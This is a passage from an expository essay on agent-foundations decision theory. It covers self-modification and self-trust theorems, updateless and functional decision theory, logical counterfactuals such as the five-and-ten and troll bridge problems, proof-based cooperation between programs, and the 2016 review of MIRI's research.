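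Let m be a modification that is available at observation o and forces the response c at observation o′, and let m̂ be its sham version. Let V(x) be the expected utility of doing x at o, and V(x, y) the expected utility of doing x at o and y at o′. In what follows, x can be any action that isn't a modification, and y can be any action.

1. V(m) = V(m̂, c), by fine-grained fairness.
2. V(m̂, c) ≤ the maximum over x of V(x, c), because m̂ is one of the options for x.
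3. This is ≤ the maximum over x and y of V(x, y), because c is one of the options for y.
4. This is ≤ the maximum over x of V(x, whichever y belongs to the best pair), by faith in joint argmax.
5. This equals the maximum over x of V(x, whichever y is best by itself), by action coordination.
6. This equals the maximum over x of V(x), because the agent already knows that it will choose the y that is best by itself.

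So the modification is worth no more than the best action that leaves the agent unmodified. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, because the agent relies on a description of how it will choose at o′ and never needs to know what it will do there.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Suppose that at o′ action A would be worth 6 and action B would be worth 5. The agent knows that it will pick whichever comes out best, but it hasn't done the full calculation and thinks there is a 10% chance that the answer will be B. It therefore values its future choice at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9. A modification that forced it to take A would be worth 6, so the agent would want to modify itself. The assumption of faith in joint argmax rules out this kind of doubt, which is the most natural reason for an agent to distrust its later self. Demski et al. compare the assumption to knowing how good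 your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation" of Vinge's principle.

They also regard the limit on modifications as severe. They expect that a better theorem could relax it, but not remove it for agents that learn. The consequences of a permanent modification never end, so the agent can never observe all of them and learn whether the change was good.

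Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the assumption that modifications form a separate class of actions whose effects are certain. Any action may now disrupt the agent's own computation, with a probability the agent must estimate. This is closer to the situation of Emmy, who is made of the same stuff as her world and might modify herself by moving clumsily near her own hardware. Demski considers the change an incremental improvement. The idea of letting instances of UDT communicate with each other came from Garrabrant, and Demski worked out the details partly with the AI model Claude 4. His *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) record that he started from an informal proof sketch that turned out to be wrong, and discarded several drafts.

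### A prior that isn't worth obeying

The agent in these theorems is unsure only about the world. If it is also unsure about mathematics, the advice to act on one's prior becomes much less attractive. Suppose a logical inductor gives "1 + 1 = 3" a probability of 10% on its first day, when its probabilities are still nearly arbitrary. Omega then says, "If 1 + 1 had been 3, I would have given you $1,000, provided that you would pay me $10 in the case where it is 2." Under the first day's probabilities, the expected value of paying is 0.1 × $1,000 − 0.9 × $10 = $91. An agent that always acted on those probabilities would keep paying long after it had learned that 1 + 1 = 2.

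Demski, Hsia and Rapoport want the agent to behave as if it had learned, except where learning would cost it something. They show what they mean with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely. Omega first tosses the coin several times so that the agent can estimate the bias. There are two ways for Omega to decide about the $100 after tails:

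| How Omega predicts the agent | What UDT 1.1 does |
|---|---|
| It asks what the agent would do after the demonstration tosses it actually saw | Pays if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11 |
| It averages what the agent would do over every sequence of demonstration tosses it might have seen | Always pays |

In the first case, paying is worth −10h + 100(1 − h) dollars, where h is the estimated chance of heads. This is positive when h is below 10/11, so UDT uses the evidence, as Omega does, to decide whether to pay. In the second case, the agent's response to each possible sequence affects its prize after all the others. The coin's overall chance of landing tails is one half, so being willing to pay after a given sequence adds $50 times that sequence's probability to the expected prize and costs at most $10 times the same probability. UDT therefore disregards the evidence, as Omega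 does, and pays after every sequence.

The general condition comes from splitting an expected value into branches, one for each possible observation:

E[u | φ] = Σ P(o | φ) × E[u | φ, o]

Suppose the agent responds in a certain way to one observation. If this supposition has almost no effect on the value of the other branches or on the probability of each branch, the agent can ignore the other branches and act as if it had updated. Demski and his co-authors would like a reasoner about mathematics to treat its early mistakes the same way, but it isn't clear how to achieve this.

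One difficulty is defining an observation for an agent that learns by thinking. Its beliefs change although it has seen nothing new, so a policy has to be a function from complete states of belief to actions. But on any day a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be longer than any sentence it has priced. The agent therefore assigns no probability to being in one of its own later states, and UDT needs these probabilities to weigh one state against another. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra conditions on an inductor's beliefs about such long sentences, which would let us treat its changes of mind as ordinary responses to evidence.

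The agent must also have sensible expectations about what would follow from each response it might give in each state, even though it will never be in most of those states. Martín Soto suggested requiring an agent that believes a general claim to believe its instances too, even when they take very long sentences to express. Soto and Demski had specified a version of UDT for logical inductors in 2023, but Demski and his later co-authors concede that it is "not a very good one", and it led to no theorem about self-trust.

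### Must a rational rule endorse itself?

Philosophers discussed the question before anyone tried to prove such theorems. Brian Skyrms noted in 1982 that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision, so a rule can be applied to the choice of which rule to use. Soares and Fallenstein call rules like CDT "not self-recommending", a term they take from Skyrms and from Christopher Meacham, who wrote about the subject in 2010. Meacham also proposed a rule similar to Dai's.

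A decision rule looks inconsistent if following it would lead an agent to abandon it. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page, compares this to someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days takes the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110. It adds that a system with such a conflict has an incentive to modify itself, which is inherently risky. This practical concern is the stronger argument for a designer, because there is little point in checking that a machine follows a rule if following it will lead the machine to replace it. An agent that distrusts its later decisions has a similar incentive, which is why *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of the research on tiling, calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications.

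A causal agent can still be consistent in the sense that it never makes a plan it later breaks. If it knows that it would refuse Omega's request for $10, it can plan for this from the start. But it would pay for a device that handed over the $10 on its behalf, so keeping to one's plans is not enough for reflective stability.

Defenders of causal decision theory deny that its advice to replace itself counts against it. *On Functional Decision Theory* considers Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. It argues that an agent that can see the million should take both boxes, because doing so is certain to yield $1,000 more. Nearly everyone who takes one box ends up with a million, and most of those who take both leave with $1,000, but this is because the predictor rewards irrationality. It can be rational to make oneself irrational in advance, but the later act is still irrational. Similarly,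 Omohundro describes an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge as a deterrent. Adopting the desire may be a good decision, but few people would conclude that revenge is therefore a good decision once the deterrent has failed.

I find no contradiction in this position.

Which act is best now and which kind of agent it is best to be are separate questions, and their answers can differ. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that updateless verdicts answer neither. It proposes treating paying Omega as something like cooperating with one's past self, a consideration outside decision theory. This view leads to the same recommendations and should seem less absurd to people who reject them. Someone who has to write the agent's code, though, still needs to answer the question of which kind of agent it is best to be, whatever that question is called.

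One can also reject CDT without requiring a rule to endorse itself. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published counterexamples to CDT that don't depend on anyone rewarding irrationality. In the best known, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but not enough to die for it, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Since he thinks he probably isn't one, under CDT he should press it, yet pressing it would be strong evidence that he is a psychopath and will die. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood finds such cases compelling and responds with a theory that stays as close to CDT as possible.

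Self-endorsement alone is a weak reason to adopt a decision rule. A rule that ranks every option by how little it changes the agent's code would always endorse itself but be useless for any other decision. UDT 1.1 has a milder form of the same defect, because the proof that it never prefers to modify itself holds for any prior, including an unreasonable one. A lack of reflective stability can rule out a decision rule for some purposes, but reflective stability doesn't show that the rule makes good decisions.

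Soto came to doubt that complete updatelessness is desirable, mainly because of what happens when several agents try it. Suppose two drivers head towards each other, and each can commit to going straight. A driver gains 10 if only the other swerves, loses 50 in a crash, and gets 0 by swerving. If each driver's prior gives a 90% chance that the other will swerve, committing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so both commit and both lose 50. Exact copies that knew they were copies would avoid this, since each would see that committing meant a crash, but agents with different priors can't be sure that their choices will match. Waiting to learn more about the other driver may not appeal to them either, because a driver who is known to respond to what the other does is easily bullied into swerving.

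Defenders of UDT reply that information can't harm an updateless agent, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but points out that the earlier self has to decide which information its later actions may depend on, and may decide badly because it knows so little. An agent that updates on everything will sometimes lose the benefits of commitment, but one that never updates has to rely entirely on its initial beliefs. There are many rules in between, but Soto doubts that any of them is best for every prior. An agent could try to work out which facts it would be better off ignoring, but it might learn those facts by thinking about them.

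## What would happen if the agent acted otherwise?

Causal, evidential and updateless agents compare actions in different ways, but each has to work out what would follow from actions it isn't going to take. What would follow is hard to define when the agent is a deterministic program. If the program will take action A, then "the program takes action B" is false in the same way as "1 + 1 = 3", and anyone with the code and enough time can prove that it is false. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a fact of this kind were different. Logical counterfactuals have no accepted formal definition.

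The standard tools of logic and probability theory don't tell us what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so a false P implies every Q. In probability theory, the chance of an outcome given an action is the chance of both divided by the chance of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

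### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly an agent can go wrong in an easy case. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. The agent and its world are two short programs, each with access to the other's code:

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and is paid the amount it takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

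This looks safe, because there seems to be no way to prove that the $5 is better. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0". We can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the agent's theory proves P.
2. Then the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, so it takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0" is also true, because a false statement implies anything.
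5. So if the theory proves P, then P is true.

The theory can prove line 5 from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. So if the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Every step of this proof is correct. P is true because the agent takes the $5, and nothing the agent sees afterwards will contradict P. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious, since the $10 looks worthless only because the agent doesn't take it.

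The agent above takes the $10 only by default, but changing this does not remove the problem. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof about what both actions lead to, shortest first, and acts on the first one it finds. It then takes the $10, because the true payoffs have a very short proof. But if we replace the world with a more complicated program that does the same thing, the proof of the true payoffs gets longer, while the spurious proof stays almost the same length. If the program is complicated enough, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

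### Ways to avoid spurious proofs

One repair, known as the chicken rule, has the agent first look for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. Suppose the agent's theory still proved that taking the $10 yields nothing. Using the world's code, the theory can also prove that taking the $10 yields $10. Together, these imply that the agent won't take the $10. The agent would find that proof and take the $10, so the theory would have proved something false. If the theory is sound, the spurious proof therefore doesn't exist.

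Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that changes the order of the search. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for an action that yields $10. There can't be a proof that taking the $5 yields $10, because the agent would act on it and get $5. The agent can prove that taking the $10 yields $10, so it does that.

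This procedure works when the agent reasons about itself, but it can give bad results for other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". The theory proves that the program never outputs "Medium", and therefore proves that if it did, it would get 3. The procedure may then select "Medium" as the best output. It isn't obvious what the right answer would mean here, and Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

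The procedure can also lose to a less capable opponent. In a game described by Vladimir Slepnev, a person and the agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

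Leaving the agent slightly unsure of its own action removes the division by zero, but it doesn't make the agent's expectations sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to be a disaster because it would then be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left. If it sometimes tried the right path at random, it could learn that the path is fine. However, acting at random can have different consequences from acting on purpose. For example, an interviewer who can read the code of an applicant for a security guard job might overlook one random theft but would not hire an applicant whose policy is to steal.

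*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes that the agent evaluate each action by reasoning about another agent built to take it. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent would consider a program that just takes the $10 and prove what that program would get. This solves the five-and-ten problem, but it amounts to the kind of intervention that causal decision theory uses, so the agent would defect against its exact copy, as a causal agent does.

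### The troll bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that defeats agents with the chicken rule and some other agents that avoid spurious proofs. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the bad reason is that the agent's theory is inconsistent and so proves everything. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0. The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing yields 10.

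Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent's theory can prove each of these steps:

1. Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. Since the agent crosses, it must have a proof that crossing yields 10.
3. This proof and the proof of B together give a proof that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But the theory can also prove that the agent crosses, by checking that the agent found the proof it needed.
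5. So the theory is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if B is provable, B is true.

By Löb's theorem, B is provable, and the agent stays where it is.

It is reasonable for this agent not to cross, because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would have exploded is strange, because anyone who trusts the theory can see that the bridge would have held.

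The problem is worse in a version with probabilities. Suppose the agent maximises expected utility but uses a form of the chicken rule, under which it crosses if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. If the agent could prove that crossing would be bad, it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing is bad. It refuses to cross rather than weigh a small risk against a gain of 10, even if an explosion would reduce its utility by only a millionth of a unit. A logical inductor that sometimes explores at random might cross safely for years, gaining 10 each time, until it discovered the argument and stopped.

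The agent's reasoning is a poor way to evaluate actions in general, although one can defend it here by saying that the troll does punish a kind of insanity and that an agent can't rule out being insane. A chess player considering an unusual move has to work out what the opponent would do next. If she instead reasons that only someone who had lost her mind would play it, and that she would therefore play the rest of the game badly, she will reject good moves without examining them.

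The example also counts against using proof length to define counterfactuals. Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that an outcome would really follow from an action if there is a short enough proof that the action leads to it and no such proof of the opposite. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs an agent for which this test gives the result that an action would yield 0, but only because the agent would take the action if its theory were inconsistent.

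### Programs that prove each other cooperative

The reasoning that costs the agent $5 can also help two programs cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's code. As before, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then it would defect against a program that differed only by an extra space.

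Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its theory is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It is less clear what happens when two FairBots meet, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates", with □ again meaning "provable":

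1. □A → B (from the second program's code)
2. □B → A (from the first program's code)
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B)
4. □(A and B) → (A and B) (from 1, 2 and 3)
5. A and B (from 4, by Löb's theorem)

So the two programs cooperate. The proof depends on what they do, not how they are written, so they can use different programming languages and, within limits, different formal theories.

In both this case and the five-and-ten problem, finding a proof of a sentence makes the sentence true. The two cases differ in which sentence is proved. *Comparing Payor & Löb* suggests turning this into a general method, where an agent looks for the best outcome it can bring about by arranging that a proof of the outcome would make it happen.

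FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think it should defect, and argue that we are too quick to think of such opponents as people who trust us. Someone with a cold could describe the virus as "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse, but wouldn't repay it by infecting friends. Their PrudentBot therefore has a second condition for cooperating, which is that it can prove its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

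For this second proof, PrudentBot uses arithmetic with an added axiom that arithmetic is consistent. Without the axiom, it couldn't cooperate with a copy of itself. The copy defects against a program that always defects because it finds no proof that this program cooperates, but if arithmetic were inconsistent, the copy would find such a proof. With the axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against the program that always cooperates, and still can't be exploited.

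No program does best against every opponent, since for any program there could be an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal, but found obstacles to that as well. They also say their theorems don't show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice, because real agents seldom have a perfectly reliable way to exchange source code, and the necessary computations might take far too long.

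### Cooperation with limited proofs

FairBot's search for a proof has no limit, so no real computer could run it. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considers a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do against each other. All of them either expected both programs to find no proof and defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

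Let p(k) be the sentence "two copies of FairBot with limit k cooperate", and let □ₖ mean "provable in at most k characters". From FairBot's code, we can prove:

for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)

Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which implies that p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. The proof fits within the limit because one general argument covers all values of k, and applying it to a particular value adds a number of characters roughly proportional to the number of digits in k. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, for example, it has only 333 binary digits, so the proof fits easily.

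Critch's theorem covers any two programs that cooperate whenever they find the required proof, provided that their limits are high enough and increase sufficiently with the length of the opponent's code. The programs and their limits can differ.

The theorem doesn't give the threshold's value. According to *Math for AI safety*, calculating it for a particular proof system is an open problem, and the calculation would start from a repaired version of Critch's argument for cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specified a proof system for such programs and checked their theory in Lean, although some of their results depend on an open question about proof length.

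*Math for AI safety* also describes a rival approach that doesn't use Löb's theorem. Each program runs the other's code and responds to what the other does, but with a small probability it acts without running anything. This prevents an endless series of simulations within simulations.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler route to cooperation. His lemma is that if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* gives the proof in six lines:

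1. x → (□x → x) (true whatever x is)
2. □x → □(□x → x) (from 1, by necessitation and distribution)
3. □(□x → x) → x (the assumption)
4. □x → x (from 2 and 3)
5. □(□x → x) (from 4, by necessitation)
6. x (from 3 and 5)

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this needs no sentence that refers to itself, and it doesn't use positive introspection (□A → □□A).

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) lets x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates". A FairBot would cooperate if it found a proof of x. Each member of this group requires only a proof that *if* x is provable, then x is true, which is roughly a proof that the group can be trusted to do what it provably will do. If every member follows this rule, the lemma's assumption holds, so they all cooperate. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that such arguments are about three times as efficient as those that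 use Löb's theorem, judged by the length and complexity of the proofs.

### Functional decision theory

A causal decision theorist could object that a FairBot should defect at the last moment. Suppose the two programs run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. What one prints doesn't affect what the other prints, so printing "defect" seems to gain a point. Critch replies that no program can ever defect while FairBot cooperates with it, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it.

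Functional decision theory (FDT) tries to build this reply into a general rule. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which several physical systems may compute. An agent with decision function F and input x should choose the action a that maximises

E[u | do(F(x) = a)]

The "do" comes from the theory of causal models. It means setting a variable to a chosen value, disconnecting it from whatever normally determines it, and working out the effects on everything else. In causal decision theory, the variable is the agent's physical act. In FDT, it is the output of the function, so changing it also affects every copy of the agent and every accurate prediction of the agent. An FDT agent therefore cooperates with its copy and takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

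To apply the formula, we need a model of what depends on the function's output. Soares and Fallenstein had already described the difficulty for a similar version of updateless decision theory. Imagine an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. If the model includes this dependence, then:

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

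If the model leaves the dependence out, defecting is better by 1, whatever the opponent does. Someone therefore has to decide which other systems would change if F gave a different output, including programs in other languages and people with only a rough idea of how the agent thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general method for this. The five-and-ten problem shows why we can't just use whatever follows logically from "F outputs a". FDT therefore depends on logical counterfactuals that it doesn't define.

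### Objections and replies

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who criticised FDT in 2018, saw these undefined counterfactuals as a serious gap. He also argued that FDT gives bad advice even where its recommendation is clear. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children, even though he already exists and his choice can't change that.

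A defender can reply that a happy, childless life was never available to him, because if the function had recommended against children, his father would have had none. The reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already accept that a choice can "affect" the past in this sense.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) has a starker case. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb that will burn whoever takes the box to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. She made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Under FDT, the agent should still take the left-hand box.

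Defenders answer that an agent with this policy would almost never see a bomb. Even if it valued its life at a trillion dollars, the policy would cost it a trillionth of a dollar on average, compared with about $100 for the alternative. MacAskill's point is that this agent *has* seen the bomb. The two sides agree about the numbers but use different standards. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020), for example, judges decision theories only by whether an agent would want to commit to them in advance, and by that standard the bomb case is not an objection.

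MacAskill's other objections don't depend on the choice of standard. Suppose a predictor only checks for an outward trait that correlates with taking one box. Under FDT, the agent should take both boxes, because the predictor isn't computing the agent's function. If her method gradually changes until she is running the agent's algorithm, FDT's recommendation must switch at some point to taking one box, even if her accuracy never changes. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's "logical control" over other systems might decrease as they become less similar to it. That could make the switch gradual, but nobody has worked out how to measure this control.

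He also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. Suppose a foreign calculator works just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It seems to be doing the same arithmetic as ours if people there read the minus sign as "positive", but not if they read it as we do, even though the machine is the same in both cases. I think this is the strongest of the criticisms, because the formula gives no answer until someone has settled which systems compute F.

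One response is to stop looking for a fact about functions and rely on the agent's own beliefs about which outcomes accompany which actions. One argument for this response is that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose expectations about what an action *would* lead to differ from what it would expect on learning that it had taken the action. But the response leads back to evidential decision theory, and so to the troll bridge problem.

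The self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues proposed in 2025 take a similar approach, so nobody has to specify which systems share their algorithm. Their priors give some probability to actions they won't take, which avoids dividing by zero. But as an agent becomes surer of what it will do, its expectations about the alternative depend more on hypotheses it considers very unlikely, like the cosmic ray that would send Demski and Garrabrant's agent to the right.

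## Are existing tools enough, or is new mathematics needed?

Researchers who study agents agree that logical counterfactuals lack a good definition, but they disagree about where one will come from. Some think expected utility theory has failed in so many places that it needs new basic concepts. Others expect that extending learning theory, computability theory and game theory will be enough. Still others doubt that rational agency has a simple exact theory at all, or that such a theory would help anyone who builds AI by training neural networks.

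### The case for new concepts

Expected utility theory works well for an agent that stands outside its world and knows everything its beliefs imply. It has problems when the agent has copies, has to predict itself or is unsure of a calculation. People who want new concepts treat these failures as clues, like the ones that led Einstein to rethink space and time. Physicists before him made accurate predictions with equations that used space and time, but this didn't mean they understood either one.

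Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, describes MIRI's method as tugging on loose threads to see where they lead. A reviewer had suggested getting around the Löbian obstacle by giving an agent a long but finite series of theories. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't planning to run such agents and didn't need help choosing how long to make the series. He was interested in the obstacle as a symptom of a wider problem with our best models of abstract reasoning, which break down when a reasoner thinks about itself.

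The practical argument for better concepts is that testing alone can miss what a powerful search will find. Soares's 2015 statement for MIRI gives an example from 2002, when the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One design had no oscillator of its own and instead used tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed the problem. This is a good reason to understand how a search works before relying on it, but it doesn't show that the understanding has to come from a theory of ideal agents, since ordinary electronics was enough to explain the circuit.

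MIRI called its part of the work "highly reliable agent designs". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes this as "one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches" to AI safety. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, of its three main challenges, this one had the most questions that researchers could already work on. MIRI also looked for questions that other people were unlikely to take up and that could not safely be left for a machine to solve.

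### The case for extending what exists

One view is that existing tools are enough. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already describe different aspects of agents and share many concepts. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism extends learning theory to incomplete hypotheses, and Hutter, Wyeth and their colleagues have combined AIXI with reflective oracles. On this view, agency may seem confusing only because it is complex, and the remedy is to learn several fields well enough to connect them.

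MIRI's own record partly supports this. Soares described its most interesting results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". Researchers used Löb's theorem to show how different programs could cooperate, and a known fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. The work used existing mathematical tools but introduced new definitions, such as "reflective oracle" and "logical inductor". The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the missing definitions will fit into expected utility theory or replace it.

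Extending existing tools can also avoid a problem instead of solving it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski objects that reflective oracles allow a kind of "prophecy", because a program can look ahead to the output of any program, including itself. We learn little from such a setup about trusting a successor whose decisions one can't predict.

Those who expect a new theory of limited agents add that it should turn into the old theory of unlimited agents as the limits on time and memory disappear, much as relativity gives Newton's results at low speeds. Others reply that any such theory would have to meet this condition, but the condition doesn't guarantee that one exists. Limited agents might need several models for different purposes, with no single elegant theory behind them.

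### The doubt about a simple theory

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to an assumption he saw behind much of this work, that intelligence will turn out to be more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists can't do this for fitness because it depends on an organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

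Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness. His main evidence was that it is messy in people and animals, and also in neural networks, the closest thing to it anyone had built. He didn't count AIXI, whose formula fits on two lines, as a counterexample because it describes intelligence only by brute force, which he compared to describing biology in terms of physics. He said he was mainly explaining his position, not justifying it, and his evidence is fairly weak, because things can look messy until someone finds the right concepts, just as planets and falling apples look very different until then.

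Better concepts can also make a subject easier to understand when it has no simple formula. Evolution and genetics made biology far easier to understand, although nobody can calculate an organism's fitness from its traits. Similarly, a laptop's operating system has to handle countless details of keyboards, screens and networks. Engineers can still understand it much better than unstructured machine code that does the same job, because they built it in layers.

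Ngo later wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the principles of agency are "scale-free", and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical work on AI alignment. He is more hopeful here about general principles than in his earlier comparison with fitness, though such principles need not be equations.

Safety may not require a general theory of agents. Programmers can write programs they can verify, even though no method verifies every program. Designers might likewise learn to build one trustworthy agent without understanding all the others. But if that agent can rewrite itself, they need to know which of its properties would survive, and this probably requires a more general theory than a fixed agent would.

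### The 2016 review

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to judge what MIRI's approach had produced. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy, four on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about their own reasoning. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) assessed four of the results. Open Philanthropy later published anonymous reviews of three papers.

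In one of these papers, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar showed how a proof assistant for higher-order logic could reason about its own logic. A reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. However, the paper had no worked example of a program that updates itself, and the reviewer said it was hard to predict how useful the methods would be in practice.

The other two papers each covered half of a problem. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that respects the logical relations between them. For example, if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1 even before anyone has proved or disproved either. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in π.

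Reviewers were less impressed by these. One wrote that the second paper's conclusions "add very little to what is already known". Another found gaps in its main proof but suspected that the authors could repair them. Before the review, Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. Afterward he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and pointed to clarifications from its co-author Jessica Taylor.

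Open Philanthropy concluded that the work as a whole was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning looks likely to do so, which makes this judgement more important now than the one about difficulty.

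MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares had given a 60% chance that outside reviewers would find *Inductive Coherence* middling, with 20% each for good and bad. For the other paper, he gave a good verdict an 8% chance. If MIRI was right that progress would make little difference to the reviews, they are weak evidence against its research. Outsiders would also have had no quick way to tell whether the research was going well.

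### What Soares conceded and what he disputed

Soares agreed with much of what the reviewers wrote. He thought practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that a reasoner using probabilities would probably escape the Löbian obstacle. He found neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty compelling by itself, but it interested him that the simple methods for respecting logic and for learning patterns turned out to be incompatible. Attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. Open Philanthropy had seen that result too, but only in person and in confidence, and only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, had reviewed it.

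One adviser objected that long-run guarantees address the wrong problem. A system that misses a pattern can be safe if it is suitably uncertain, while one that satisfies *Inductive Coherence* may be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The adviser preferred work like a recent correction to Q-learning, a standard method for training agents by reward. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good a situation is, and their correction also improved neural networks' performance. Soares agreed that this work was useful but thought other researchers would do it without MIRI.

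He traced most of the remaining disagreement to two beliefs. He thought that aligning a highly capable AI would be very hard without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI people built first. The first belief is still disputed. Events so far have counted against the second, because the most capable systems built since then are trained neural networks whose developers did not start from a theory of how such networks reason.

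One objection is that real agents would rely on rules of thumb. Soares replied that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. This is a reasonable argument for finding out which kinds of self-reference are reliable. The argument is weaker if a system's rules of thumb come from training and don't approximate any method a theorist has described.

### What the funder did next

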